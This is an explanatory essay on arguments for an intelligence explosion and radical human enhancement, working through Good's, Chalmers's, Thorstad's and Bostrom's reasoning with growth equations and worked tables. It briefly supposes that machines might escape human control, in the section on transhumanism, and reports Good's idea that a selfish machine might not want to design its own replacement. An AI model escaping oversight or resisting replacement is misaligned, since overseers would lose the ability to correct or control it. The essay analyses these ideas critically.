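# The intelligence explosion and radical human enhancement: how strong are the arguments?

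## What the two claims say and how to test an argument for them

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), with years of progress happening in months or less, because AI systems have begun to improve AI. Nobody has observed one. Transhumanism is the view that technology can and should raise human capacities far beyond their present limits, such as by giving people lives of several centuries, minds well above that of the cleverest person yet, or perhaps an existence as software on computers. The two ideas have developed together, and the same writers often hold both. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) combined them in one forecast. He expected human thought to merge with technology, after which people would live as long as they wanted. By the end of this century, he expected them to think mostly with hardware far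 more powerful than a brain.

### Three things called "the singularity"

The word in Kurzweil's title has at least three meanings, and they rest on different evidence.

The oldest of the three ideas comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build a better one still. Futurists later called this process the "singularity".

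Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted Good's mechanism but emphasized the failure of prediction. Once minds greater than ours drive events, he wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), "our models must be discarded". This is a claim about a limit on what people can know beforehand. Vinge did estimate when we would reach that limit, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

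Kurzweil uses the term for a smoother change. He holds that technology has always accelerated, and that the Singularity is the stretch of that same curve where change becomes too fast for an unenhanced person to follow. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) states that growth rates there "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". He also rejects Vinge's horizon, since he thinks people can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

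Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the discussion into these three schools and noted that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. The modest claims are that change speeds up, that smarter minds would make the future strange, and that smarter minds could make still smarter ones. As an example of the conflict, extending today's computing trends smoothly to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will neither make the future unpredictable nor break the trend by working faster than people do. The strong form of Vinge's horizon also looks too strong on its own. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. You would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, but a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still predict that it will win.

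### What "intelligence explosion" means in current work

Recent research papers mostly use the term "intelligence explosion" instead, but they define it differently. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their September paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Alan Chan works at GovAI, an AI policy research institute. In the same month, a group of economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), reserved the term in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for something much more extreme, AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up even though nobody adds staff or computing power.

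Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the term for that middle notion and calls reaching infinity in finite time "another reasonable definition". *The Singularity* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives a looser definition, in which each AI creates a more intelligent AI, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. This definition doesn't mention speed, so a series of machines that each took thirty years to design the next would qualify.

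Suppose that AI research ran twenty times faster than now for six months, then returned to its old pace because it lacked computing power. That would produce ten years of progress in half a year. This would be a momentous intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, but progress would neither sustain itself nor go to infinity. So evidence for years of progress in months does not establish the kind of explosion that Cunningham and colleagues define. Readers need to know which definition an author is using before they can judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

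### The growth equation

Infinity in finite time sounds like a slip of the pen, but some quite simple equations have this property. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the one that most models in this field share:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant that sets the initial pace, and p, the growth exponent, fixes how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. (Ord writes the exponent as r. Chan and colleagues use r for a different quantity, so p is the safer letter.)

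If A = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year, capability initially grows at 10 per cent a year whatever the exponent p is. Its later growth depends entirely on p.

| Exponent | A after 9 years | Years at which A reaches 2, 4 and 8 | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.1 | 8.3, 20, 36.6 | keeps falling |
| p = 1 | 2.5 | 6.9, 13.9, 20.8 | stays at 10% a year |
| p = 2 | 10 | 5, 7.5, 8.75 | keeps rising; A is infinite at year 10 |

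In the last row, p = 2, so doubling capability quadruples the speed of improvement, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before: five years, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. Infinitely many doublings would fit into ten years, so capability would reach infinity by then. Every exponent above 1 gives singular growth, meaning growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if its equation held throughout. At p = 1 growth is exponential, like money at compound interest. Between 0 and 1 it is slower than exponential, at p = 0 it is linear, and below 0 it is slower still.

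The exponent p is hard to estimate from real data. The three cases are almost indistinguishable after the first year, when A stands at 1.10, 1.11 and 1.11. An exponent above 1 can also take a long time to show. With p = 1.1 and the same start, capability becomes infinite at year 100, but at year 50 it is still growing at only 20 per cent a year. The record up to then would look like healthy growth that had picked up somewhat. So p determines whether capability ever becomes infinite, but it is a poor guide to whether anything dramatic will happen soon.

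Growth can be super-exponential, with a percentage rate that keeps rising, and still never reach infinity. Ord gives an example that replaces A^p with A multiplied by its own logarithm. Capability then grows as a double exponential, which means its percentage growth rate rises exponentially, but it remains finite at every date. Kurzweil thinks the history of computing shows this pattern, so he is right that his own Singularity contains no infinity. The power-law equation excludes this case because every super-exponential path in it reaches infinity at a finite date. The choice between Tadepalli's two definitions therefore makes no difference in his model, though it could in the real world.

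Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Some physical or practical limit would take effect before the date when the equation reaches infinity, as overcrowding ends the exponential growth of a population. A singular equation can still describe growth well up to that point, and if the limit is many orders of magnitude above the present level, people would still have to live through that growth.

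Intelligence has no agreed unit, and in many recent models A measures efficiency instead, meaning how much AI work a given stock of computers can do. Ord points out that such a model describes a "labour explosion", with ever more workers of the same ability, and leaves open whether any of them gets cleverer.

### Elasticity and diminishing returns

The exponent p is what economists call an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. A 1 per cent gain in capability raises the speed of further improvement by about 0.5 per cent if p = 0.5, and by about 2 per cent if p = 2. Similarly, if a laboratory doubles its research staff and makes 41 per cent more discoveries a year, its elasticity of discoveries with respect to staff is 0.5.

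That laboratory faces diminishing returns: each further unit of an input adds less than the unit before, because the new researchers may repeat one another's work or the easy discoveries may already have been made. Progress still continues. Even at p = 0.5, capability rises by a larger absolute amount every year, and only the percentage rate falls. Cunningham and colleagues sort the outcomes by the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to the level already reached, counting every way the level affects the speed. If the elasticity is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls toward zero. At exactly 1 the rate is steady, and above 1 growth accelerates by itself. They add that the elasticity may change over time. It may exceed 1 for a few years and then fall as some input runs short, in which case the acceleration would be real but temporary.

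### The two parts of transhumanism

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, using it for the belief that humanity can transcend itself. The philosopher Max More gave it roughly its present sense in 1990. Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Bostrom later defended transhumanism in academic journals.

Transhumanists claim that radical enhancement is feasible and that it is valuable. The feasibility claim is that technology can raise lifespan, intelligence or another capacity far beyond the range of any human so far. This is much easier to defend if it means "possible under the laws of physics" than if it means "available to people now alive". The value claim is that radical enhancement would be good, or at least that people should be free to pursue it. Biology, medicine and engineering bear on the first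 claim and ethics on the second, so establishing one does not establish the other. For example, *The Singularity* reports that the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes enhancement because enhanced people would probably not share the values of present ones, an objection someone could accept along with every forecast in Kurzweil's book.

Each of the report's two subjects could help bring about the other. AI that does the work of human researchers could, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compress decades of science into years or months, and longer healthy lives might be among the results. In the other direction, two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involve enhancing people, either by improving the human intellect biologically or by connecting brains and computers so closely that the user counts as superhuman. People with better minds could then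 design the next improvement, repeating Good's loop without a thinking machine.

Either claim could be true without the other. AI could improve explosively while people keep ageing, either because experiments and clinical trials take years no matter how clever their designers are, or because the machines escape human control. Medicine could also double the human lifespan over two centuries of ordinary research, with AI as a minor tool.

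### Testing an argument

An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion. For example, "If p stays above 1, AI capability reaches infinity; p will stay above 1; so AI capability will reach infinity" is valid, whatever the value of p. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument about infinity is almost certainly unsound, given the physical limits. A modest example of a sound argument is "Any life far longer than the documented record of 122 years counts as radical enhancement; 300 years is far longer; so a life of 300 years counts."

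Most arguments about the future are meant to show that a conclusion is probable, not certain. They have inductive strength if the conclusion is probable assuming the premises are true. For example, "Computing grew cheaper in every decade of the last century, so it will probably grow cheaper in the next decade" is fairly strong. The argument is weak if the conclusion is instead that computing will probably grow cheaper in each of the next hundred decades.

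An argument is invalid if its premises can be true while its conclusion is false, and the growth equation can help find such cases. One argument to test is "AI helps to make better AI, so AI progress will keep accelerating." If p = 0.5, better AI speeds up the making of better AI, but the percentage growth rate falls every year. The argument needs a further premise about the size of the exponent p, and that premise has to be supported by evidence. An argument is also invalid if a key term changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. For example, an author who shows that years of progress may soon fit into months can't conclude from this that an intelligence explosion in the sense of infinite capability is near.

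An argument also becomes weaker with each uncertain premise it needs. If it has five independent premises, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. The conclusion may be more likely than that, since it could be true for reasons the argument leaves out. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 50 per cent chance, and gives AI a 50 per cent chance of defeating ageing if the explosion happens, is giving very long lives a 25 per cent chance by that route. Any further confidence in very long lives has to come from what biology and medicine can do without an intelligence explosion.

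## The argument that machines will design better machines

Most arguments for an intelligence explosion build on a few sentences in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Written out in steps, his argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
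3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. Each later machine could do the same, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good left step 4 unstated, but it follows from step 3. The first machine is no better than the best machine people can design, and it can design something better than that. This assumes that a better machine is possible and that somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine.

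Step 5 doesn't follow. By definition, the first machine is a better designer than people, but the definition doesn't imply that the second machine is a better designer than the first. The second might be better at physics and chess but no better at designing machines, in which case the series would end.

Even if every machine designs a better one, whether capability explodes depends on how much better each new machine is. In each row below, human capability is 1 and the first machine's is 10 per cent higher.

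| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 13,781 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation) | 1.33 | 1.67 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (half the gain before) | 1.21 | 1.21 | about 1.21 |

Every machine in the table beats its predecessor. If each gain is 10 per cent, capability passes 100 times its starting level at the 49th generation. If the gain halves each generation, capability never passes about 1.21 times its starting level. In the middle row, capability has no upper limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to grow tenfold. The premise that each machine can design a better one is therefore compatible with an explosion or with almost no progress. The premise also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Even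 at a steady 10 per cent, a tenfold gain needs 25 generations, which would take about two years if each lasted a month and 250 years if each lasted a decade.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had considered one way his argument might fail, which was that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". He thought it "odds on" that there was none, but that if there was one, explosive progress would have to come from "specially bred men and women". But the series with halving gains levels off even if there is no ceiling. Far better machines may be possible even though no machine in the series can design them.

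### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to repair the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), and answered 26 commentaries on his article in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, and he attaches the proviso "absent defeaters" to all four:

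1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

This argument is valid, since each premise supplies the condition for the next, but its time limits are loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the conclusion and still expect nothing dramatic for two hundred years. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the commentators, thought this too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but it would not come close to producing a gap as large as the one between a human and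 a mouse.

The phrase "absent defeaters" weakens the argument more, because it makes the conclusion conditional. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Someone who is certain of all three premises but sees a 60 per cent chance of a defeater should give AI++ only a 40 per cent chance.

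The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk in New York and attacked it in a 2009 post on Rationally Speaking. He thought the defeaters reduced the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". That is too harsh on the published version, because if machines simply lacked the ability to design much better machines, the third premise would be false, and this would not count as a defeater.

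Resource shortages are harder to classify. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that one could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. Suppose a series of machines stalls for lack of computing power. If the shortage is a defeater, the argument survives but no longer predicts an explosion in a world with limited computing power. If it isn't, the third premise has to rule out such shortages, and nothing in his case for that premise does. He does say that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+, but he also notes that most feedback loops in nature stop for lack of some resource.

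Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to go on. Good had already written that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to prevent AI+, the consensus was that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then develop it first. This was an informal poll of one group, but their answer gives a reason why a ban by a single country might not last.

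The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012) that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much. If superintelligence is likely, it has probably arisen already, and superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that we probably live in one. Our creators would then destroy us before we became a threat to them. Chalmers answered that most simulations would run unobserved, as when scientists leave a program running overnight, and would pose little danger to whoever ran them. In any case, destruction by our creators would be a defeater, so Prinz's scenario is compatible with all three premises.

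### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An objection from the philosopher John Searle implies that such an emulation would have no mind. It would still count as AI, because Chalmers defines "intelligence" in this argument as only behaviour and dispositions to behave. Other critics, including Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, deny that any computer program could reproduce human thought. But they accept that the brain is some kind of mechanism, and engineers could in principle build that kind of mechanism, whether or not it counts as a computer.

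Chalmers's second reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that this inference may rest on a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, everyone asking how hard it was to evolve would live on such a planet, so our existence is weak evidence of the difficulty. The separate evolution of fairly clever animals such as octopuses is better evidence, because we could have existed without them. Because of this objection, Chalmers gave evolution a secondary role and rested the premise mainly on emulation.

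By his "seat-of-the-pants" estimate, one century would be enough to simulate individual brain cells and their connections, a second to capture whatever else matters inside the brain, and a third to add a body and surroundings. Because his argument allows for this much time, a critic has to claim that human-level AI will remain out of reach for centuries, which is much harder to defend than the claim that it is not coming soon.

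Chalmers bases the second premise on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. But if machine learning produces a human-level system, its makers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Machine learning has driven most of the progress in AI since 2010, so the premise looks stronger now than it did then.

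Chalmers says that AI+ follows immediately from the definition of an extendible method, but it doesn't quite follow, because an improvement on an average human mind could still fall short of the cleverest human. This is a smaller version of the gap in Good's argument, since "more intelligent" does not specify how much more. But the distance from an average human to the cleverest is short compared with the distance from a mouse to a human. To deny that machines could cross it, you would have to think that human brains are close to the limit of either what is possible or what people can build. Chalmers finds both unlikely, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum.

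### The proportionality thesis

The argument needs its third premise to get from slightly superhuman machines to vastly superhuman ones. Chalmers fills this gap in Good's argument with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

For example, if human intelligence is 100 and the best machine people can design has 110, that machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers. The proportionality thesis implies that the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best people can design, so it reaches at least 121. The next reaches at least 133, and so on, as in the first row of the table. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, it arrives by the 49th generation.

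In the series with halving gains, the first machine also has 110, but the best it can design has only 115.5, which is 5 per cent above the best human design. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence therefore produces a 5 per cent increase in design capacity. That is an elasticity of about 0.5, and the proportionality thesis requires at least 1. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller increases would reach a limit. Chalmers pointed out that he had defined each machine in his series as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That definition excludes McDermott's series, but whether anybody can build the machines it describes depends on proportionality.

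Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. He also recognises that its truth depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Growth that is proportional on one scale will be less than proportional on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore asks for a scale that fits our ordinary judgements of intelligence, but those judgements are a poor guide to whether one superhuman machine is 5 or 10 per cent cleverer than another.

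At a talk Chalmers gave at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience tested the argument with a parody. The parody defines a superteacher as one who surpasses all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this, although it has the same form as Good's argument. Chalmers answered that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. He has to show that designing AI is different. It may well be, since designers can enlarge a machine, unlike a pupil's brain, but this is a claim about computers and research that no definition can establish.

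The thesis also treats design capacity as a fixed maximum, the best machine a designer could ever produce. In research, though, what a designer can produce usually depends on earlier work. Today's engineers are not much cleverer than those of 1965, but they build far better computers because they start from what earlier engineers left them. The growth equation describes this kind of progress, which continues even when the exponent p is below 1. Machines could therefore fall short of proportionality and still keep improving, as human engineers have, though perhaps not explosively.

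Chalmers considered the thesis the most promising target for an opponent. In his reply, he called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had concentrated on the thesis, since he suspected that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Percentages of intelligence make sense only if intelligence is a quantity. Pigliucci complained that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++ in his talk, and that nobody could tell them apart without measuring intelligence, which is notoriously hard. The published article defines them by ranking machines against people and mice, but gives no unit. The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again* describes a related doubt from a discussion with Chalmers, that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" and so might not explode even if some of the tricks improved.

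Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that any scale people devised would be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a scale would still measure something people care about, so an explosion measured on it would matter. His reply is fair, but it helps only if such a scale exists.

Chalmers gives a better answer by dropping the word "intelligence" altogether. He needs a capacity G, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself. People must be able to create systems with more G than they have, and systems with more G must be able to create systems with proportionately more again. He also needs a link between G and some other capacity H that people care about, such as an ability to reason about science, so that if G explodes, H will too. Pigliucci had already mocked this move as an unspecified quantity tied to unspecified capacities by an unspecified function, but Chalmers's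 article does specify the form of the function. Even a collection of separate abilities could explode if one of them was the ability to create better collections.

This makes the conclusion weaker. Chalmers requires only that a large enough increase in G will always produce some small increase in H, so H may grow much more slowly than G. Suppose G grows by 10 per cent a generation and each doubling of G adds 1 per cent to H. This meets his condition, but G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations, while H takes about 3,400. An explosion in programming ability might therefore bring only slow progress in medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers accepts that the strength of these links is an open question, and suggests that a link to science is more plausible than one to happiness. He adds that a brilliant programmer with no talent for medicine might still be able to build a machine that has it.

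So the doubt about intelligence doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean we can't assume that evidence about one ability applies to the others. The argument also still depends on proportionality, since G has to satisfy it too.

### Turing and the average human

Chalmers supports proportionality by comparing Alan Turing, the pioneer of computing, with an average person. He suggests that their capacities for design differ relatively little, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would design "nothing of importance". If small differences between designers make such large differences to their designs, a machine 10 per cent better than its predecessor might produce a successor more than 10 per cent better than itself.

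In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) made the attack that Chalmers had been hoping for. He calls Chalmers's argument "the observational argument" and has two replies to it. The first is that it samples a single moment. Turing worked at the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, and a sceptic can agree that returns were high then. The explosion needs them to stay high through many rounds of improvement, whereas Thorstad's wider case is that research generally gets harder as it advances. Chalmers can stop at AI++, so he doesn't need proportionality to last indefinitely. He does need it to hold over something like a hundredfold increase in intelligence, and one comparison between two humans can't show that.

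Thorstad's second reply is that the example switches between intelligence and design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. Chalmers could avoid this problem by talking about design capacity throughout, as his own argument about G permits. But then the example has to show that a small advantage in design capacity produced a machine with a large advantage in design capacity, and Thorstad doubts that Turing's machines could design anything. He also questions whether the difference between Turing and an average person was small, since Turing's achievements are evidence that it was large.

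This second reply seems decisive against the example. The arithmetic is also a problem, because comparing a computer with nothing gives no percentage to set against the difference between the designers. None of this shows that proportionality is false. Testing it would require a series of AI systems, each of which had helped to design the next, and a measure of how much each gain in ability added to the following gain, but no such series existed in 2010.

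Chalmers also gives an argument from speed, which works even if proportionality fails. If each generation of machines needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that runs twice as fast, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, though perhaps only at a very distant point. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog. That would take a speed-up of about 160 million times. Good expected electronic parts to run about a million times faster than brain cells. At that rate, five years of thinking would shrink to under three minutes, though the Manhattan Project also needed physical work such as enriching uranium.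 The machines in the series with halving gains never become more than 21 per cent more capable than people, but at such speeds they could still produce years of progress in months, provided that fast enough hardware exists and the work is mostly thinking.

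## The argument that improvements get harder to find

Chalmers's proportionality thesis fails if each gain in design ability takes more work than the one before. That possibility is central to the main philosophical case against an intelligence explosion, Thorstad's 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he questions how fast they would improve.

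### What Thorstad denies

Thorstad defines the "singularity hypothesis" as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate, and that this growth will continue until it causes a break in human history. At that point, machines would be several powers of ten more intelligent than the average human and in control of our future.

He allows for prolonged exponential growth as well as singular growth, but points out that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. Most defenders therefore have faster growth in mind. In Nick Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within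 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

The growth also has to be sustained. A reader commenting on Kruus's *Summary* (2024) of the paper asked why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people stop being the smartest agents in the world, however long the growth lasts.

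Ten years of AI progress in six months would be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, but it could fall far short of the hypothesis Thorstad argues against. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, he discussed a "weak singularity hypothesis" on which AI improves without accelerating and need not far surpass people. He called it "an entirely different claim" and accused its defenders of backpedalling. It is a different claim, but that doesn't make it false, and a world that saw only the weaker kind of explosion would still change very quickly.

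### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives these reasons, in this order:

1. **Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.** Growth this fast for this long is improbable before we look at the evidence, so it takes strong evidence to make it credible.
2. **Good ideas become harder to find.** Research is like fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer.
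3. **Bottlenecks.** One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of a computation can run faster and the rest can't, the whole will never run more than ten times faster.
4. **Physical constraints.** The best transistors are only about ten atoms wide, circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. **Intelligence grows more slowly than what feeds it.** Huge increases in processing speed and memory have brought much smaller increases in what computers can do.

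Thorstad acknowledges that these reasons don't make an explosion physically impossible, but says they put the burden of proof on its defenders. The abstract of his 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", and the published version calls them "undersupported".

The demand for extraordinary evidence is a rule for weighing evidence, so it can only raise the burden of proof. Physical limits would rule out infinite growth, which hardly anybody expects, but they may leave room for a thousandfold increase. A strict bottleneck would rule out a sustained explosion, but it could still allow a tenfold speed-up, which would fit ten years of progress into one. The remaining two reasons, that ideas get harder to find and that intelligence lags behind its inputs, could refute the hypothesis if the effects were strong enough, so we need to know how strong they are.

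One commenter on Harris's *Summary* (2024), another account of the paper, complained that Thorstad doesn't make clear what counterargument he would accept. Economists have an equation they can use to decide what to measure, at least for the claim about ideas.

### The research equation

Charles Jones, an economist, introduced it in 1995. In the notation that Ord uses, it reads:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

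- A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda), the elasticity of progress with respect to staff, allows for duplicated effort and time spent coordinating. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at λ = 0.5 only 41 per cent faster.
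- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0 they don't, and a fixed staff raises technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage growth rate halves each time technology doubles.

When the research workforce stays the same size, the growth exponent p is 1 − β. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, β is above zero, so p is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential, which rules out an explosion.

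A growing workforce can make up for this. To keep the percentage growth rate steady, L has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time technology doubles. Economists often use the inverse ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r = 2, doubling cumulative effort in a field quadruples its technology.

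### How much harder have ideas become?

The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They split growth into two factors, the number of researchers and the productivity of research. If a technology keeps improving at the same percentage rate while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less to that rate. They applied this method to computer chips, farming, medicine and the records of individual firms. In field after field, research effort had risen substantially and research productivity had fallen sharply.

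Their leading example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an early version of the paper, the industry's research productivity was falling by about 6.8 per cent a year, or halving roughly every ten years. Chips kept improving because the industry increased its research effort fast enough to compensate.

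Thorstad adds two examples from other studies. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The blog Nintil, citing a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, reports that the pattern also appears outside the United States.

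So β is very probably above zero in most fields, but a rough estimate from the chip figures is surprisingly small. At a doubling every two years, chip density doubled 21 to 22 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, which puts r at about 5 and, if λ = 1, β at about 0.2. This treats research effort as the only input, but the industry also built ever more expensive factories, so the true returns to research alone may be lower. Even so, in this standard example of ideas getting harder to find, they got harder quite slowly compared with the progress they brought, although the drug figures look much worse.

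Whether improvements have become harder to find also depends on how we count them. Research productivity has fallen sharply if we count doublings of chip density, but on the figures above, a researcher in 2014 added over 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, notes that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s. It says it is unsurprising that doubling the density again takes 25 times as many researchers, on its count, and questions why exponential growth should be treated as normal.

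### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's argument for an explosion depends on the same kind of quantity. His formula is:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one point. If designers put in 100 units of effort a year and each point takes 20, the system gains five points a year. An explosion requires high optimisation power and low recalcitrance for a sustained period.

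Bostrom gives five grounds for expecting low recalcitrance. Three are improvements that engineers could well make. After emulating one brain, they could simplify the emulation or emulate other people. They could train a system on far more material, such as the entire Library of Congress. They could also run it on more or faster hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think that the gains would be big and lasting enough for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulations may soon meet diminishing returns. Thorstad also points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far".

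Bostrom's other two grounds are that a single clever software insight might produce a leap to superintelligence, and that an AI's general reasoning might become good enough for a leap in which it takes over its own improvement. Thorstad answers that these restate the hope behind the hypothesis without giving evidence for it. He seems right about the single insight. The second claim is easier to test now than in 2014, because AI systems already do part of AI research.

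Bostrom makes two quantitative assumptions to get from low recalcitrance to infinite intelligence in 18 months. The first is that an AI's contribution to the design effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance this would give only exponential growth, so he also assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Doubling intelligence then doubles the effort applied and halves the effort needed for each further point, so improvement becomes four times as fast, and p = 2. His evidence for falling recalcitrance is that computing capacity has doubled about every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which implies that the effort needed for each additional unit has kept halving.

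Thorstad thinks this misreads history in two ways. The effort wasn't constant, since sustaining Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers, and the intelligence of computers didn't double every time their capacity did. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's model wouldn't produce even exponential growth if it used the correct history.

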